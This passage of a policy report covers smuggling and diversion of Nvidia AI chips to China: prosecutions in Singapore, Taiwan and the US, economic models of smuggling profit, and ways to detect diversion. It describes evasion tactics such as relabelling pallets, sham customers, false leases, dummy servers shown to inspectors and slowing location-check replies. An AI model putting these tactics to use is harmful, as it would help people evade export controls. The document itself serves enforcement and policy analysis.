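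Singapore's main case began with an anonymous tip-off. In February 2025 police raided several companies and charged three men over servers that Dell and Super Micro, an American server maker, had supplied to Singapore firms. The servers had then gone to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said Singapore did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. He thought at the time that the false statements were in customs documents, which would have made Singapore's agencies the victims.

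The charges filed since then mostly concern what the buyers told their suppliers. Prosecutors accuse three managers of the Aperia group of conspiring to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user. The Singapore Police Force (2026) says the man controlling another company, Luxuriate Your Life, told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them out, and that he falsely claimed to be its employee.

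On 13 November 2026 prosecutors extended the case to Aperia's customers. They charged a director of one buyer, who was also chief operating officer of another, with 41 counts of acquiring the benefits of crime, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). The two companies had bought 917 servers from Aperia International, and police say the director had reasonable grounds to believe that Aperia had obtained them by fraud. Each count carries up to ten years in prison. Five people and six companies now face charges.

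Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore* reports that the servers were worth more than US$100 million in total. If the total was close to that figure, they cost about $109,000 each on average, less than half the price of eight H100s, so many were probably not top-end AI machines. The authorities say only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the fraud charges do not depend on whether they did.

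The cases are still pending. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, lawyers for Aperia's former chief executive and the group's companies said their clients will contest all the charges and described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with several countries' rules. The buyer's director and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027.

Prosecutors relying on fraud law have no false statement to charge if the supplier never asks who will use the servers, or if the buyer truthfully says it will resell them. They also need evidence of what the buyer told the supplier, and much of it may be in the supplier's files in the United States.

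### Taiwan's charges over 130 servers

Taiwan can prosecute the export itself, because its Foreign Trade Act requires a permit to export listed "strategic high-tech commodities". The list broadly follows the European Union's. Taiwan also keeps a list of foreign companies that exporters need permission to supply with these goods, and it added Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC to that list in June 2025.

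On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, charged a group of people with illegally exporting servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. AP's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, including an Nvidia employee and two people from Super Micro, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. Prosecutors say 74 servers reached China, 50 of them through Indonesia, 16 directly, and eight through Japan and then Hong Kong. Another 56 are still in Taiwan after an attempt to send them failed.

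If each server held eight chips, 592 B300s reached China. Their combined TPP equals that of about 2,000 H100s. This is a tiny share of China's total but well above the amount that BIS now lets a foreign data centre rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

The sellers' own staff were supposed to do much of the checking. The prosecutors' document says Nvidia's sales of high-end servers need a strict review, and staff must visit any customer buying more than eight. The prosecutors call an Nvidia manager the "key figure" who authorised the release of the chips. Some defendants allegedly created fake websites and false information, and some allegedly set up the Japanese company that handled eight of the servers. If the allegations are true, a visit by an official with no stake in the sale would have been harder to get around.

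Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for four of the defendants. Nvidia says it will work with the authorities, and Super Micro says its cooperation led to the arrests of two former employees. Taiwan's legal reach is strongest over people and goods still on the island. Taiwanese investigators need Indonesian shipping and company records to trace the 50 servers that went through Indonesia.

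### Thailand and the unnamed company

Thailand's commerce ministry administers the country's main law on sensitive exports, a 2019 act on trade in items related to weapons of mass destruction. Like Malaysia's directive, the act was written to address weapons, so it may be hard to apply to servers bound for an online retailer.

The American claims gave Thai officials little information to start from. The US Department of Justice alleged in March 2026 that a Southeast Asian firm, identified only as "Company-1", had helped send Super Micro servers to China. Bloomberg News, citing unnamed sources, identified the firm as OBON, a Bangkok company linked to Thailand's national AI initiative, according to AsiaOne's *US suspects Nvidia chips smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand, Bloomberg News reports*. Alibaba, which the report named as a customer, denied any business ties with OBON or Super Micro.

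A Thai prosecutor would need shipping papers, contracts and evidence that someone broke Thai law, and a newspaper naming the firm provides none of these. The firm's reported link to a national programme may also make an inquiry politically awkward. Thai authorities are not known to have charged anyone or answered the claims in detail.

The licence requirement that the United States imposed on Thailand in November lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stop a suspicious order before it leaves the supplier, but does nothing about servers that have already passed through Bangkok.

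### The Megaspeed investigation

The investigation of Megaspeed shows that two governments can cooperate on a case and still not give each other enough evidence. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it takes American export law extremely seriously. Neither the United States nor Singapore had announced charges against it by late November 2026.

The US Commerce and Justice departments published their account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024, after its monitoring systems flagged a possible diversion of chips. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, Business Today reports. That month BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an end-use check, an official visit to confirm that exported goods are at their declared location. The agents also interviewed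 a Megaspeed executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

Singapore had begun investigating Megaspeed and several other companies in February 2025. According to The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences*, its home affairs ministry says it first learned of the American interest in Megaspeed at the check on 24 June. By that account, both governments had been investigating the company for about four months without Singapore knowing.

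HeadTopics' *Singapore bars Alice Huang, linked to Nvidia CEO, since February* describes the check as voluntary, but a company has a strong reason to agree to one. Kurland (2024), a senior BIS enforcement official, told the US Senate that BIS can put a company on its Unverified List if it cannot complete a check, which makes further American exports to the company harder. Singapore's police, who had stronger powers, interviewed the executive and impounded her passport on the day of the check.

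Singaporean police then had trouble getting evidence from abroad. Companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether the servers had gone on elsewhere, contrary to the companies' declarations. They needed records from Super Micro, which gave "limited cooperation". Singapore asked American officials on 7 July 2025 to help persuade Super Micro to cooperate, and repeated the request several times from September, with little result.

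In February 2026 the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that the executive had committed offences over the declarations. They returned her passport but gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, and barred her from returning to Singapore. The police are still investigating six other people and Megaspeed itself. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so the police cannot simply call them in for questioning.

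American officials have not explained why they gave so little help. The Justice Department answered questions by pointing to its March 2026 case against Super Micro's co-founder and two others, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. If prosecutors held evidence back to protect that case, they weakened Singapore's investigation.

Commerce added Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List on 23 November 2026, 17 months after the check. Eight days earlier, Senator Maria Cantwell had sent a letter accusing the department of delaying restrictions despite repeated national security warnings, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. China's Foreign Ministry called the American action an abuse of export controls, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore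 cloud company Megaspeed*.

The delay can be defended only in part. BIS needs only reasonable cause for a listing, so it did not have to wait for criminal charges. Nvidia had already stopped selling to Megaspeed, but its no-sell list binds only Nvidia, while an Entity List entry also restricts server makers, distributors and anyone else selling American technology. Investigators sometimes leave a suspect unlisted so as not to reveal what they know, but Megaspeed had known about the investigation since the day of the check.

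Malaysia's position changed several times in two weeks. On 12 November Johari said that if Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, had bought chips for its own use in data centres, "I cannot see what law that we need to use", according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The next day his ministry denied having cleared the company. By 18 November Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

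After the American listing, Malaysia went further than the Entity List requires. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, in The Straits Times, reports that the trade ministry had data-centre operators told not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. The ministry could do this within days and without proving that anyone had broken Malaysian law. The instruction may move the listed companies out of the data centres, but it does not show where their chips have gone.

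### What cooperation requires

Many countries will order someone to hand over records or extradite a suspect for another government only if the conduct would also be a crime at home, a condition called dual criminality. Selling H100s to a Chinese chatbot company breaks American law but may break no law in Malaysia or Singapore. An American request is more likely to succeed if it describes a false statement to a supplier, which is more likely to be a crime there too. Malaysia could also add advanced AI chips to its list of strategic items, which need an export permit whatever their use. A trader in Penang who shipped the chips without a permit would then commit a Malaysian offence. Honest exporters would need permits too, and renting a Chinese company access to chips in Malaysia would remain legal because the chips would not leave the country.

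The governments also have to combine their records. Suppose an American supplier records selling 100 servers to a Singapore firm, Singapore customs records 100 going to Malaysia, and a data centre in Johor has 40. Each set of records looks normal on its own, and only someone who sees all of them can tell that 60 servers are missing. Singapore and the United States are working on a way to share such information so that, in Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's words, "America can do its own enforcement" (The Straits Times, *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*). This would give Washington more evidence, but it would not by itself get Singapore the Super Micro records it has requested.

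It can even be unclear whether one country has asked another for help. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that Singapore had asked Malaysia for information about the servers in its fraud case. The Straits Times reports that in November 2026 Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said his country had received no formal request from Singapore or the United States about Megaspeed. Both statements can be true if the earlier request concerned other companies or went informally between police forces. If each country named an office to handle requests and used a standard form, both would at least know whether a request had been made.

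An inspector then has to check the servers in person, which requires the technical training to tell a B300 server from an ordinary one and to match serial numbers with sales records. The inspector also needs a legal right to enter, because a company with something to hide can refuse a voluntary visit. Johari says he needs shipping manifests before he can act against re-exporters. His own customs service should hold some of them, but a smuggler may have described the servers as something else.

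Inspectors also need the power to hold goods on reasonable suspicion. Malaysia's 30-day notice requirement gives officials time to stop a shipment only if the exporter reports it. In the Aperia case, Singapore's police could stop the sale of a house worth about S$55 million, but the servers had already left for Malaysia. Taiwan still has 56 of the 130 servers in its case, and its courts have no way to recover the 74 that reached China.

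## How chips and computing time pass through intermediaries

An intermediary is a trader, reseller, forwarder, shell company or data centre that stands between the seller of AI chips and their real user. Most intermediaries do ordinary business. American prosecutors and private investigators have documented several ways that others supply Chinese users. Some of these clearly break American law, such as lying about a shipment's contents or destination. Renting a Chinese company time on chips in Malaysia was generally lawful until November 2026, although BIS now says some of these rentals were illegal from 2023.

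### Operation Gatekeeper

Operation Gatekeeper is a US investigation of a network that bought Nvidia chips in the United States and sent them to China under false descriptions. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for them. The department also charged two other men, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, with conspiring in related shipments. Both are presumed innocent unless convicted.

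Covering Katy, a local news site in Texas, reports from court documents that Hsu bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth of chips from a supplier in North Carolina but paid only $53 million. Prosecutors estimate that about $50 million worth reached China, which is less than a third of the larger sum but most of what Hsu had paid for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) takes a figure of 1,776 chips from the plea deal, which works out at about $28,000 each, close to the normal price of an H100.

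An American company can buy H100s from an American supplier without an export licence, so the network began with straw purchasers, companies that pretend to buy for themselves. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), which contains BIS special agent Fox's sworn statement against Yuan, gives the fullest account of what allegedly happened next. Trucks took the chips to warehouses in New York and New Jersey, under orders that gave the number, weight and size of the pallets but not their contents. In May 2025 an undercover agent watched two workers cover Nvidia's labels with labels for "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. The boxes' outer labels described the contents as an "adapter group" made in Taiwan.

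A New York shipping company had been declaring "adapters" bound for an air freight facility near Toronto as exports that needed no licence. The Canadian filings named the seller as a Colorado company, but its address was a shared office where nobody had heard of it. Papers for one consignment showed the same company selling to a logistics firm in Hong Kong. Dividing the work like this lets a network use companies that know little about the plan. A trucking firm can honestly repeat what its customer told it, and a customs officer sees a declaration for adapters going to Canada.

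BIS detained $30.3 million worth of equipment from the New Jersey warehouse, including 91 boards that each held eight H200s. Members of the network thought the undercover agent had stolen the goods, so they paid him $1 million to return them. Fox alleges that Yuan organised the people who inspected the equipment before the payment, and that at least four of them worked for his company in Virginia.

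After BIS took the goods, according to Fox, the network discussed which company to present as the buyer. A planning document described one candidate in Colorado as a shell that could not survive close scrutiny, and suggested building it a simple website. The document also listed contracts, purchase orders and invoices that someone still had to fill in. Complete and consistent paperwork is therefore weak evidence that a sale took place as described, since a network can write it after officials ask for it.

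### Super Micro and the alleged sham customer

Relabelling pallets suits a trade worth tens of millions of dollars, but to obtain billions of dollars' worth of servers, a network needs a customer that the manufacturer will accept as the end user, meaning the company that will run them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro with arranging this: its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. Super Micro is not a defendant and says the men deceived it.

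The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how servers allegedly reached China through a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1". Liaw and Chang allegedly told its executives to order servers as if for the firm's own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. Brokers with Chinese customers helped decide how many servers Company-1 should order and where they should go.

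Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to NonPro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which summarises the indictment. Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped to produce false leases that made it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it bought. To pass inspections, the group allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of non-working copies of the servers. Insiders are also among the accused in the Taiwanese server case.

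Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed sources who identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok firm. The indictment does not name OBON, and Quartz (2026) reported in May that American authorities had not publicly accused it of wrongdoing. OBON's chief executive denied any involvement, according to HeadTopics' *Thai-based OBON Corp. Suspected of Smuggling Super Micro Servers to China*. In May 2024, OBON had announced plans to deploy Super Micro servers for Siam AI Cloud, which later became an official Nvidia partner. If Bloomberg's sources are right, the alleged front company had a genuine reason to buy servers, which would have made its orders harder to question.

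### $2.5 billion and $510 million

In the Super Micro case, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors do not claim that all of them went to China. They say that at least $510 million worth of those servers were diverted there between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure covers only machines assembled in the United States and is not an estimate of the total that reached China.

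Prosecutors have not published a total for the alleged diversion. Epoch AI quotes a passage from the indictment that says "most" of the servers Company-1 ordered went to China. If "most" means more than half by value, the total is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion, the range Epoch uses. Epoch equates $2.5 billion to about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would buy about 16,000.

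Company-1's purchases from Super Micro grew quickly. It was Super Micro's eleventh-largest customer in the 2024 financial year, when it spent $99.7 million, according to Fortune (2026). That year ended in June 2024, so roughly $2.4 billion of the purchases must have come in the following 18 months, an average of about $31 million a week. The alleged diversion in April and May 2025 ran at about $170 million a week. The AI Diffusion Rule was due to take effect on 15 May, which may explain the faster pace.

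The Wire China's *Inside Job* (2026) calculates that 5% of Super Micro's revenue in 2024 and 2025 came from the alleged front company. Super Micro's compliance staff were therefore questioning one of its most valuable customers, allegedly against the wishes of a co-founder who sat on the board. Export controls rely heavily on suppliers to check their buyers, and this case suggests that those checks are weakest for the largest orders.

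### University contracts and trade records

C4ADS, an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers for signs of restricted Nvidia chips (C4ADS, 2026). In the trade data it found 50 shipments that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is roughly the price of one server with eight H100s.

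C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. It read procurement contracts dated from 1 July 2025 to 15 January 2026, according to its earlier fact sheet, *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026). The chips were often a small part of a large order for many products, and the sellers were often regional resellers without established licences to sell Nvidia products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, bought four A100s from a company that was not an authorised Nvidia distributor.

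A purchase contract shows that a restricted chip was for sale in China, but not how or when it got there. Nvidia could sell A100s to China without a licence until August 2022, so a reseller might have imported those four legally and kept them in stock. C4ADS also cites a Shanghai Maritime University tender for two A800s and ten gaming cards, but the university had not yet awarded it, so it proves only that the university wanted the chips. Epoch AI points out that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so buyers there have little reason to hide them.

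The university purchases are also the last step in a supply route rather than a separate route. Unless a reseller's chips were old stock, someone had to bring them into China, possibly through a network like the one Operation Gatekeeper exposed. Adding C4ADS's figures to those from the criminal cases could therefore count some chips twice.

Costello (2026), of the data company WireScreen, searched more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records for military buyers. He traced 374 organisations linked to these purchases, including army units, defence universities, shell companies and traders. Some notices on official military procurement sites openly named Nvidia products. He concluded that the controls had caused friction and shortages but had not stopped the military from getting advanced American chips.

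C4ADS investigated who owns Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The $4.6 billion is the value of everything Megaspeed imported, and C4ADS does not present it as an amount smuggled. If Megaspeed's ultimate parent were a Chinese company, its suppliers would have needed licences from November 2023 under the headquarters test, even for chips that never left Southeast Asia.

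C4ADS's totals are far smaller than those from the criminal cases, mainly because of the evidence investigators needed before they could count a chip.

| Case | Value | Period | What investigators needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| University purchases | $1.7 million | Six and a half months | A contract that names a restricted chip |
| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 | Trade records that name the chip |
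| Hsu's shipments to China | About $50 million | Eight months | Payments, shipping papers and a guilty plea |
| Company-1's shipments to China, as alleged | At least $510 million | About three weeks | Private messages and company records |

A search of trade data for H200s will miss a box labelled "adapter group". C4ADS's method therefore works best for finding sellers who describe their goods accurately, and large smugglers have the most reason not to. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. They are useful because they show that similar shipments recur along the same routes, which a single prosecution cannot show.

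### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

A Chinese company can send its data to a data centre in Malaysia, train a model on rented chips there and bring back the model files without moving any chips. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there, and they planned to take the finished model home. If each server held eight H100s, the company had access to about 2,400 chips, more than three times what a data centre can now rent to Chinese customers without a licence.

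Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report cited in The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology*. These tenants are therefore a normal part of the local industry, although they may not use 65% of Johor's AI chips, since much of the capacity they lease may run ordinary cloud services. As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described such rentals as generally permitted under American rules if the provider observed the limits on military and similar uses and checked its customers against sanctions lists.

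Renting is also cheap compared with smuggling. An H100 that costs about $31,000 from a normal supplier would cost about $47,000 from a smuggler charging a 50% premium. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would pay for more than two and a half years of continuous use, including electricity, cooling and repairs. The tenant also does not risk having the chip seized and can switch to newer chips when the contract ends. The one advantage of a smuggled chip is that American officials cannot cut off its owner's access.

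Since November 2026, the legality of renting computing power has depended on how many chips Chinese customers can use and who owns the tenants, neither of which can be determined by inspecting a server.

### When smuggling pays

A smuggler who loses a seized shipment completely makes money on average if

(1 − chance of seizure) × (1 + price premium) > 1 + extra cost

All amounts are shares of the chips' normal price. The left side is the average income from each dollar's worth of chips, and the right side is the cost of buying and moving them. With a 50% premium and a 5% extra cost, smuggling pays if

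(1 − chance of seizure) × 1.5 > 1.05

so it pays until the chance of seizure reaches 30%.

Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. It also lists two cases from press investigations with both prices. In one, chips that cost about $50 million from the manufacturer resold for $103 million, and in the other, chips that cost $180 million resold for $230 million. The table still uses the assumed extra cost of 5%.

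| Premium | Source of the premium | Smuggling pays until the chance of seizure reaches |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | Sale for $230 million | 18% |
| 50% | Low end of Epoch's range | 30% |
| 100% | High end of Epoch's range | 47.5% |
| 106% | Sale for $103 million | 49% |

Hsu's losses seem to have been below even the lowest of these limits. About $50 million of the $53 million worth of chips he paid for reached China, a loss of about 6%. Fox puts the purchases of a Houston company that matches Hsu's at $60 million or more. At $60 million, the loss would be 17%, still just under the lowest limit. These are rough estimates for one network, and smugglers who lost more may have given up unnoticed.

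The formula leaves out punishment, which can come long after a successful delivery. Suppose the premium is 50%, the extra cost 5% and the chance of seizure 10%. The smuggler makes an average profit of 30 cents on each dollar's worth of chips. If there is also a 25% chance of punishment later, the penalty must be at least 1.2 times the value of the shipment to wipe out that profit. Hao Global faced a maximum fine of twice its gross gain. If the gain is the 50% markup, that fine only equals the value of the shipment, so it would not be enough by itself. Prison is a further deterrent that is hard to express in money, but it matters less to an organiser in Shenzhen whom American police cannot arrest.

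A higher chance of seizure also raises prices. If smuggling adds 5% to the cost of chips, smugglers need a premium of 17% to break even when officials seize 10% of shipments, 50% when they seize 30%, and 110% when they seize half. Stricter enforcement therefore works partly like a tax. Buyers who need chips least stop buying first, while a company in a hurry to train a new model may keep paying.

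### How trade moves to another route

Suppose smugglers can sell chips in China for 50% more than they paid and can choose between two routes. The direct route adds 5% to their costs and carries a 10% chance of seizure, so they earn an average profit of 30 cents per dollar's worth of chips. The route through a third state adds 10% and carries a 15% chance of seizure, for an average profit of 17.5 cents, so smugglers prefer the direct route. If American officials raise the chance of seizure on the direct route to 35%, smugglers would lose an average of 7.5 cents per dollar there and would move their trade to the third state. To make that route unprofitable too, officials would have to raise its chance of seizure to about 27%, and they would need the third state's help.

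Operation Gatekeeper is a small-scale example. Fox describes a separate batch of 85 A100s, worth about $663,000, that left Yuan's office in Virginia for a warehouse in New Jersey. The packing slip listed a company in Germany as the destination. After BIS agents visited the warehouse, the shipping company changed, and within days the network had papers naming a new customer and the chips were booked on a flight to Taiwan. BIS detained the shipment before it left.

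Other prosecutions show several routes in use during the same years. The US Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* announces charges against four people over Nvidia chips in a Florida case. In another case, the department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* accuses three people of seeking chips from a Californian company to send to China through Thailand. Taiwanese prosecutors describe shipments through Indonesia and Japan.

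Buyers also move between legal and illegal supplies. After the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China by July, according to a Financial Times investigation cited by Epoch AI. The most popular was the much stronger B200, so some buyers may have wanted smuggled chips even if the H20 had stayed legal. Epoch adds that black-market demand seemed to fall when Washington lifted the H20 restriction that July. Beijing then restricted H20 imports itself, and it is unclear whether smuggling recovered.

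Licensed H200 sales could reduce the smugglers' premium in the same way. The Korea Times reports that American chipmakers have won approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, although approval does not guarantee delivery. If legal supplies cut the premium on H200s to 10%, smuggling them would become unprofitable once officials seized 4.5% of shipments. The licences do not cover B200s or B300s, so smugglers would still have a market for those.

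The November 2026 rule could push trade in the opposite direction. A Chinese company that loses access to 1,000 H100s it rented in Johor can rent chips in the United States, where the new control does not apply, or look for an operator willing to hide the company's identity. It can also buy smuggled chips. If many companies do, the premium on those chips will rise, making it worthwhile for smugglers to take more risk.

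Closing a route can still reduce the total number of chips smuggled, because some routes carry far more than others. Hsu's chips took eight months to reach China and were worth about a tenth of what Company-1 allegedly sent in three weeks. A network that loses its sham customer can go back to straw purchasers and relabelled pallets, but it would need dozens of them to move as many chips. Each additional company might also make a mistake or talk to investigators.

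## How diversion is detected

Investigators can look for diverted chips by checking customs records, the buyer's electricity supply, or signals from the chips themselves, or by counting the chips on site. The cheaper methods cover many shipments but mostly give grounds for suspicion rather than proof. Inspectors can establish that a particular server is missing, but they reach few sites.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate how hard each would be to evade, based on their judgement rather than tests. The table gives their ratings for the main methods and adds trade statistics and power checks, which are not on their list.

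| Method | What it needs | Whose consent it needs | Difficulty of evading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade statistics | Customs records from both ends of a route | Nobody's, if the records are published or on sale | Not rated |
| Power check | The order and proof of the site's electricity supply | The buyer's, and perhaps its power company's | Not rated |
| Customer checks | Names, owners and intended use | The customer's | Medium |
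| Audits of rented computing | Billing records and usage logs | The data centre's | Medium |
| Location by signal delay | Timed replies from working chips | The chip owner's | High |
| Video inspection | Live pictures of servers and serial numbers | The data centre's | Medium |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | A register of chips and owners | The chip owner's | High |
| On-site inspection | Serial numbers and access to the building | The data centre's and usually the host government's | High |

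### Comparing trade statistics

Two countries' records of the same trade are called mirror statistics. Suppose Taiwan reports exporting $500 million of servers to Malaysia, but Malaysia reports importing only $380 million of servers from Taiwan. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. If those add 5%, Malaysia should have recorded $525 million, so the gap is $145 million, and some of the servers may have gone elsewhere.

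Mismatches between export and import records can also have innocent explanations. Servers that leave in December and arrive in January count as exports in one year and imports in the next, and the two customs services may file the same machine under different codes. Goods that only pass through a free-trade zone may never count as imports.

Company accounts can mislead in similar ways. Nvidia used to record sales by billing address, and Singapore's share rose from 5% to 18% after the first controls. The rise made a US House committee suspect diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawmakers demand answers from Nvidia over suspected GPU diversions to China*, although few of the goods went to Singapore. Nvidia later switched to recording sales by customers' headquarters, which removed Singapore's separate line, and on 2 December 2026 Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren asked the company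 why it had made the change, as IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'* reports.

Records of individual companies' imports are more useful. Bloomberg examined those of OBON, the Bangkok firm its sources identified as the buyer in the Super Micro case. OBON's imports under the customs code for AI servers fell steeply after Super Micro audited the buyer and paused shipments in October 2024, then rose steeply in April and May 2025. An analyst could have noticed that surge without anyone's permission, but it would not have shown whether the servers stayed in Thailand.

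Auditors with access to company files could trace a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the final data centre. Avellar and Grunewald give this method a low rating because smugglers can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers whose files American auditors cannot easily obtain.

### Testing an order against its power supply

A buyer cannot run more servers than its electricity supply allows. A supplier can therefore estimate how much power an order needs:

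power needed = (value of order ÷ price per server) × power per server

The alleged front company in the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers. UKNIP's *Nvidia chip sales to Chinese-owned firms under scrutiny* describes an unrelated proposed sale of 300 Nvidia B300 servers for $120 million, or $400,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion buys 6,250 servers, which would need about 88 MW before cooling, assuming each draws 14 kW. Many of the servers were probably older and cheaper, but this changes the total only slightly. If they averaged $250,000 and 10 kW each, the same money would buy 10,000 servers needing 100 MW before cooling.

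In May 2024, OBON had announced a small data centre in Bangkok. If OBON was the buyer, a supplier had good reason to ask where the company would find another 80 MW or so. The false leases that prosecutors describe would have satisfied a supplier that asked only for paperwork. Asking the landlord or the power company is a better check, though they may need the buyer's permission to answer.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Megaspeed's landlord in Malaysia ended the company's contract in April 2026 and gave 68.4 MW of capacity to another customer. By the same calculation, that could power about 4,900 servers at 14 kW each, worth just under $2 billion at $400,000 each. Megaspeed reportedly imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, more than twice as much. It may have put the rest in other data centres, and it may have spent some of the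 money on networking equipment. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one".

A shortage of power at a buyer's site is a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove diversion, because an honest buyer may be waiting for a grid connection or may have several sites. After delivery, officials can monitor a site's electricity use, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre without the owner's consent. But Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misclassifies other computing as AI training.

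### Checking customers and what they use

Electricity records do not show who is renting the chips. To identify the renters, data centres have to check their customers, and suppliers have to check the data centres. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that the November 2026 rule already gives suppliers a legal reason to check data centres.

In an ordinary check, a data centre collects a customer's registration, address and accounts. In risky cases, Avellar and Grunewald would add the customer's parent companies, individual owners and directors, and how and where it intends to use the chips. Staff or commercial software then compare the names with American lists of restricted companies. A match gives the data centre a reason to refuse the customer or apply for a licence. The check fails if the ownership database is incomplete or out of date.

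Customers can also split their work among several data centres. Ansari describes a proposal for each provider to count the chip-hours a customer uses and raise a warning as the total nears a limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. But no provider would see the others' counts, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Audits of rented computing go further. From billing records and usage logs, an auditor can estimate

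operations performed = peak speed × share of peak achieved × time × number of chips

A Chinese company that rented 500 H100s in Johor and ran them at half their peak 8-bit speed would perform 10^24 operations in about 23 days. Yet 500 chips is well below BIS's threshold of 758. An audit of total operations can therefore reveal a large training run that a limit on the number of chips would miss.

A customer's total computing use does not reveal what the customer was computing. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy from signs such as power use and network traffic, but the data centres were cooperating. Nobody has systematically tested the software against customers who disguise their work.

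### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip's location can be checked from a distance because no signal travels faster than light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light in optical fibre travels about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip over fibre and gets a reply 4 milliseconds later, the chip is at most 400 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, so another device in Singapore cannot answer for it unless someone has extracted the key.

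A quick reply shows that a chip is near the trusted server, but a slow one does not show that it is far away, because congestion or a detour may have delayed the signal. Owners can also slow replies on purpose. A private fibre line can carry replies faster than the ordinary internet, though never faster than light. If the people running the check assume that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond, they will conclude that a chip with a 10-millisecond round trip is within 500 km, when it could be 1,000 km away. An attacker who takes over the server can falsify the times.

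This method suits Malaysia better than northern Vietnam. Hanoi is less than 200 km from China, so with a limit of 400 km, a chip could be on either side of the border. Avellar and Grunewald recommend more servers near places with a high risk of diversion, and a central register of where each chip should be.

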